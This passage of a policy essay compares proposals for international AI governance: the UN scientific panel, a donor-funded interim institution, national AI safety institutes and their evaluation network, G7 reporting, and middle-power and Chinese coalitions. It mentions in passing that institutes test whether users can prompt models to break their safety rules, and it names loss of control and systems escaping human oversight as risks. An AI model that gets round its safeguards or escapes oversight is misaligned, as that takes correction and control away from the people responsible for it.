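The panel can leave a question open when it summarises research, but a regulator has to decide whether to grant a licence. The panel could write that the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic remains poorly understood. The commission would have to turn the same uncertainty into a range of estimates, and under the proposal's precautionary rule, regulators would give the most weight to the worst estimates. The commission would also need better information than the panel gets. The protocol would oblige states to allow monitoring of AI facilities, while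 the panel has no right to monitor them and depends largely on what companies and researchers publish.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a body like the UN panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that too much of one can make it lose the other. States gave the panel much more freedom than the IPCC has. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

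Independence from industry was less controversial in principle, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The other 36 can dilute any bias those four bring to a broad survey of research, but the four would have a direct conflict of interest if the panel's ratings could shut down a product line worth billions of dollars. The CIGI proposal does not specify who would appoint the commission or what ties to industry its members could have.

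The panel's procedures would also come under attack. States could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write them. That may be good enough for an annual report, but a company that had just lost the right to develop its best model would look for any flaw in how the experts chose their evidence, and with improvised rules it would find many.

Oweke adds that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, because UN agencies compete for money and influence over AI. That office nonetheless coordinates the secretariat. As a safeguard, the UN has the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to a different body, the United Nations University, on administration. The experts have also promised not to take instructions from any government.

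### The interim institution

Harris and Deb proposed starting before governments had settled any of this. They wanted one or more philanthropists to give tens of millions of dollars for an Interim International AI Institution, with 50 to 60 experts working full time in one place. The UN could take it over after three years, or sooner if possible. They called it "interim" to acknowledge that such a body needs a democratic mandate in the long run.

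Its first job would be to help any government or legislature writing AI rules. It could offer legal drafting, technical advice, translation and even legislative strategy. Harris and Deb had seen lawmakers in California, home to many leading AI companies, struggle to find people who understood both the technology and the law. If the same experts advised many countries, those countries' laws would also be more likely to be compatible.

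The staff would also develop tools that governments could adopt later. These would include a prototype licensing and registration standard, tested and ready for any country that wanted to make it binding, and tools to detect AI-driven influence campaigns or search the dark web for systems that generate child abuse images. The institution would write guidelines on training data, human rights and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release. It would help standards bodies coordinate, for example on watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and direct research towards public problems such as climate change and health. The staff would record what worked and what failed to advise a permanent successor.

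The budget is small for such a long list. At $30 million over three years, 55 experts would cost about $180,000 each per year, including travel and meetings. That might pay for good advice on drafting laws, but it would not buy much computing power. Harris and Deb also want the institution to build a global version of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing and data. They want AI companies to set aside some of their capacity for researchers, but a private institute cannot make them do so.

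They write that foundations already active in AI could "easily" pay. They roughly estimate that US private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third comes to around $17 million a year. An institution costing $10 million a year would have needed the equivalent of more than half of that, although they stress that their estimate is a minimum.

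### Turner's gift and the power of donors

Harris and Deb's main precedent is the $1 billion that Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pledged to the UN in 1997. The United States was then withholding more than $1 billion in dues to protest the UN's inefficiency, and Turner at first wanted to cover the debt. He set up a separate charity to pass on the money, the United Nations Foundation, which later raised hundreds of millions of dollars more from other donors.

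UN officials kept considerable control over how the organisation used Turner's money. The money goes through a UN fund with an advisory board chaired by the Deputy Secretary-General, and a joint committee coordinates the two sides. Harris and Deb suggest that the interim institution could copy this arrangement, or that its funders could donate the whole institution to the UN by the same route. However, Turner gave to an organisation that governments had founded half a century earlier and still controlled, whereas the interim institution would begin with donors and no member states. The precedent therefore supports the handover better than it supports the first three years.

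Their other example shows the risk of donor influence. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018 and 2019. Only the United States gave more, contributing $893 million, or about 15 percent of the budget, which puts the foundation's share at roughly 9 percent. Critics already worry about the foundation's influence on global health at that level, and the interim institution would depend on one or a few donors for its entire budget.

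Harris and Deb accept that philanthropic wealth "is never apolitical" and that the institution must have checks on its funders. They want civil society groups to advise the donors, which is a weak check because donors can ignore advice, and they see the move to the UN as the eventual remedy. They do not propose a board that donors could not dismiss, or a rule against money from people with a stake in AI companies. Such a rule would matter because several of the philanthropists they credit with bringing innovation to the field, including Bill Gates and Pierre Omidyar, made their fortunes in technology. Some governments would probably also see a foreign-funded institute's help with "legislative strategy" as lobbying.

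No foundation is publicly known to have funded the institution. The UN AI office that Harris and Deb expected by the end of 2025 was not created. Member states left it out of the Global Digital Compact, and the nearest equivalent is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers digital policy as a whole.

The UN's scientific panel has received money from a foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, as well as from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, according to its secretariat. The fund belongs to the organisation where Deb worked in 2024. The General Assembly had already created the panel and chose its members, so the fund had much less power than the founder of a new institution would. But the panel does not help legislatures write AI laws, and neither it nor the Dialogue has a licensing standard ready for countries that want one.

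## AI safety institutes and coalitions of middle powers

Several governments already have AI safety institutes, which are publicly funded technical organisations. Unlike the UN's scientific panel, they test AI models directly. Their staff might check whether a new model can break into a computer network, or whether a determined user can prompt it to break its safety rules, and then report to ministers and the developer. The institutes can rarely stop a release, and most depend on companies to give them access voluntarily.

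### The international network

The UK and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, governments agreed to connect these and later institutes in a network, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues thought could help build consensus on policies and norms. The network, which does not include China, launched in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

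In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to work on research, testing and guidance, and to include more countries. It qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can keep any test result to itself.

The network still had the same ten members in 2026, but it had dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then, the British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

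The new name fits the work fairly well. Members meet alongside large research conferences and compare ways of measuring what AI can do. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

NAAIMES's guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on tests that software marks automatically, often with another language model as the grader. It tells them to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, and to avoid tests so easy that all the best models score alike. It also recommends keeping the questions private, because a model trained on them will look more capable than it is. A badly chosen prompt makes a model look less capable than it is, so evaluators should try different prompts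 before concluding that a model lacks an ability. They should also compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgement.

### The Canadian institute

Canada's April 2024 budget promised C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million for a safety institute. Cass-Beggs welcomed the institute that month and suggested eight principles for its design. Besides the points in the table below, he wanted it to use Canada's existing AI research centres, have strong leadership and be flexible enough to attract good staff.

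He also wanted a body inside government to turn the institute's research into policy. It would bring together officials from public safety, national security, privacy, competition, innovation and foreign affairs. Without such a body, researchers might show that a model was dangerous but no official would be responsible for responding.

| Cass-Beggs's recommendation | What the government set up |
|---|---|
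| Scientific independence | An institute led by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a department that also promotes industry |
| Close links to government and national security experts | A government research stream that covers cybersecurity |
| A narrow research agenda | A mandate that runs from AI-generated fraud to loss of human oversight |
| Work with foreign institutes | Founding membership of the network, and agreements with Australia, South Korea and the UK |
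| Privileged access to Canadian computing power | No such access in the institute's published description |
| A counterpart in government | No counterpart at launch, but a minister for AI since 2025 |

The Canadian government opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 with two research streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds academics at the three national AI centres (Amii, Mila and Vector) and elsewhere. The National Research Council, a federal agency, runs the government's own projects, which da Mota and Cass-Beggs expected to include classified work.

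That December, they wrote that the institute had many of the features experts had recommended, but they asked for two changes in emphasis. They wanted it to concentrate on global catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, that countries can address only together. They also wanted part of its research to go to law, social science and the humanities. Technical tests cannot settle who should permit the development of a dangerous system, or how much public risk its benefits would justify.

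Their case rested partly on Canada's interests. The next generation of general-purpose models might cost tens of billions of dollars each, so Canada was unlikely to produce a company like OpenAI. It might gain more from smaller systems that are safe by design, and from expertise in testing, verification and diplomacy.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has only partly followed this advice. It still lists impersonation and fraud alongside systems that could escape human oversight, and describes its goal as advancing the science of AI safety. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs have the better argument on priorities. Banks and the police already have strong reasons to study fraud, while few public bodies study loss of control. C$50 million will not fund much work on either if the institute tries to study both.

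Much of its visible work since then has been with other countries. It tests models jointly with foreign counterparts and has a memorandum with Australia. In July 2026 it signed another with South Korea's institute, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The same day, it published its first blog post, which recommends that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and methods but withhold details such as biological weapons questions or ways around a model's safeguards.

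In October the British and Canadian governments renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. They agreed to regularly exchange findings on new capabilities and risks, and to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They are still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated testing.

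### What licensing would require

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give national bodies a much harder job. Their proposed agency would accredit "national or other AI safety organizations" to license and audit companies. The existing institutes are natural candidates, although the paper does not name them. Most would need new laws first, because a licensing body must be able to demand access to a model and refuse a license to a company that does not provide it.

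The institutes would also need a common pass mark. In an invented example, the agency denies licences to models that score above 50 percent on a test of hacking skill. One institute uses simple prompts, measures 40 percent and grants the licence. Another spends a week improving the prompts, measures 60 percent and refuses. The company would therefore apply to the first institute. The network's guide would help the two institutes get closer results, but it does not cover how to interpret them, which a licensing decision depends on.

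The guide also leaves out most of the tests that matter to the CIGI safety protocol. To judge whether a model could help terrorists make a pathogen, a licensing body would want to compare what people can do with and without the model, and try to break its safeguards. To judge the risk of losing control, the body would study how the model behaves when working independently over long periods, and how inclined it is to act against instructions. NAAIMES considers all of these tests outside the guide's scope and says later publications may address them. The next topic is tests of AI agents.

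Accreditation would also create problems of trust. The agency could check a national body's work only by seeing its full tests and results, including the biological and cyber material that the Canadian institute thinks evaluators should withhold. Governments might not want to show that material to international staff.

National interests would also be an obstacle. In February, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American centre, wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Such advocacy is normal in a forum for comparing methods, but it would be a conflict of interest in a body that decided whether American companies could build their next models. The Canadian institute would face a similar conflict because it is part of a department that promotes industry. The CIGI paper does not specify how independent an accredited body would have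 to be.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has tried to get information from companies without inspecting them. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven actions in areas such as risk management and security. Italy's presidency led to a reporting framework the next year, in which companies voluntarily answer a long questionnaire about safety incidents and how they find and reduce risks. The G7 runs the scheme, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, with the OECD.

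Before Canada hosted the 2025 G7 summit, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) pointed out in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* that a company completing the questionnaire gets recognition under the Hiroshima brand even if its answers are false or its safety practices are poor. They proposed that governments make reporting compulsory for companies in their jurisdiction, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. A country could instead write its own reporting rules, as long as they were compatible with the G7's.

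They also proposed a review council with members from several sectors. It would read the submissions, publish the best practices it found and recommend improvements to companies. It would suggest changes to the code and the questionnaire, and help G7 and OECD governments adopt compatible policies.

The council could shame a company that gave vague answers, but it would struggle to catch false ones because it would have no right to inspect models or question staff. Compulsory reporting would also apply unevenly. Canada could require reports from Cohere, its leading developer, but would have to rely on procurement conditions to influence most American companies. Da Mota and colleagues accept that their approach is piecemeal. They chose the Hiroshima process because no other transparency scheme could match its participation by the United States and the largest American developers.

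A year later, da Mota returned to the process with a different aim. Canada's proposed AI law had died in January 2025. In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argue that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow Canadian rules. They propose that countries recognise each other's assessments, share documentation templates and let companies test a system against several sets of rules at once. This would mostly help small firms with compliance costs, and 85 percent of Canadian technology companies have fewer than ten employees. Their proposal requires no new institution, but each country would have to trust the other's testers, as it would under a common licence.

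### Coalitions without the great powers

By 2026, many Canadian proposals no longer assumed American cooperation. Policy experts met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report. Governments had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to support this review of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, oversees its more than 100 expert authors. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported fears at the meeting that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Some attendees wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to set guardrails themselves.

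Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, favours "variable geometry", a different coalition for each issue. In *Carney’s Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age*, Daley thinks this suits AI, because Canada needs different partners to secure its chip supply than it does for model safety. He worries that the coalitions will turn into a series of deals, with standards written by whoever owns the computing power. To prevent this, he wants every coalition to respect the same minimum rules on matters such as procurement, subsidies and the security of critical infrastructure.

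In *Should Canada Lead a Global Middle Power Trade, Security and Digital Alliance?*, Kalash and Webb prefer one formal alliance with a small interim secretariat. Its members might include Australia, Brazil, Japan and the UK, and each could choose which joint projects to enter. Universities and think tanks would do the early work, since great powers might retaliate against a government that took the lead. Harris and Deb also wanted to start outside government, but they listed AI tasks for their institution. Kalash and Webb also cover trade, border security and cyber defence, and do not say what their alliance would do about AI safety.

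Canada's June 2026 AI strategy would expand the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a small partnership with Germany and other countries on AI research, standards and infrastructure. In *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, Marijan approves of the idea but finds it underdeveloped. She wants the partners to share computing infrastructure and agree on standards for trustworthy AI, and adds that managing the most dangerous military uses will require talks with rivals. In *Months On, Carney’s Variable Geometry Remains Welcome but Insufficient*, Paikin argues that coalitions of friendly countries do not address the underlying dispute over who writes international rules. He is writing about world order in general, but his objection applies especially to AI because the United States and China, which are outside the coalition, build most of the leading models.

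The Canadian government suggested a more specific institution in September 2026, when Carney said that a global "technology stability" body resembling the Financial Stability Board would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed the idea with G7 counterparts and said the body would evaluate AI models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

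The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It monitors risks to the world's financial system and coordinates the work of national regulators. It has no legal power over its members, who carry out its recommendations through their own laws and review each other's progress. It does not examine banks' new products before they go on sale. Solomon's board would examine AI systems before release, so it would need the access that AI safety institutes now have to negotiate. National financial regulators already had power over banks when the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, but few countries have a regulator that could act on a warning about an AI model.

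In November, Canada joined Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong (Scott, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

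Even so, six governments got two of the leading American developers to sign without Washington. Middle powers can evidently deal directly with some of these companies, at least while the commitments are voluntary. It would be far harder to get a company to accept a binding limit that made it lose a year's lead over Google.

### China's organisation

China launched its own coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The 29 founding signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, and none is Western. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the organisation as part of China's effort to set the rules for AI as its models catch up with American ones.

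CIGI's closest analysis of WAICO is *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, by senior fellow Alex He. According to the paper, WAICO will concentrate on helping developing countries use AI. Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 training places, along with cooperation centres for regional groups such as the African Union. Alex He expects China to pay for much of this, and compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded earlier. WAICO also supports open-source AI and ties its work closely to the UN, whose Secretary-General attended the launch.

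In He's view, WAICO may become more a China-centred coalition against Western technology controls than a universal forum. Its lack of Western members supports this view, but what it offers is appealing. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also wanted poorer countries to have access to AI, and WAICO has promised training, while their protocols on access and benefit sharing remain proposals.

The two plans diverge on safety. A tier-two licence in the CIGI proposal might require a developer to protect its model's weights from theft, which a developer that publishes its weights cannot do. WAICO promotes an open ecosystem in which Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, as Moonshot AI promised at the same conference to do with Kimi K3. If such a model moved into the licensed tier, China would have to choose between the treaty and a policy of open weights that wins it friends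 and customers.

That conflict could shrink. He thinks China's commitment to openness depends on its companies being behind, since openness helps them attract developers and spread their products abroad. He cites reports that Beijing is already restricting foreign access to the weights of the most advanced Chinese models. Closed Chinese models would fit the CIGI licensing rules better, but would give WAICO's members less of the access China offered them.
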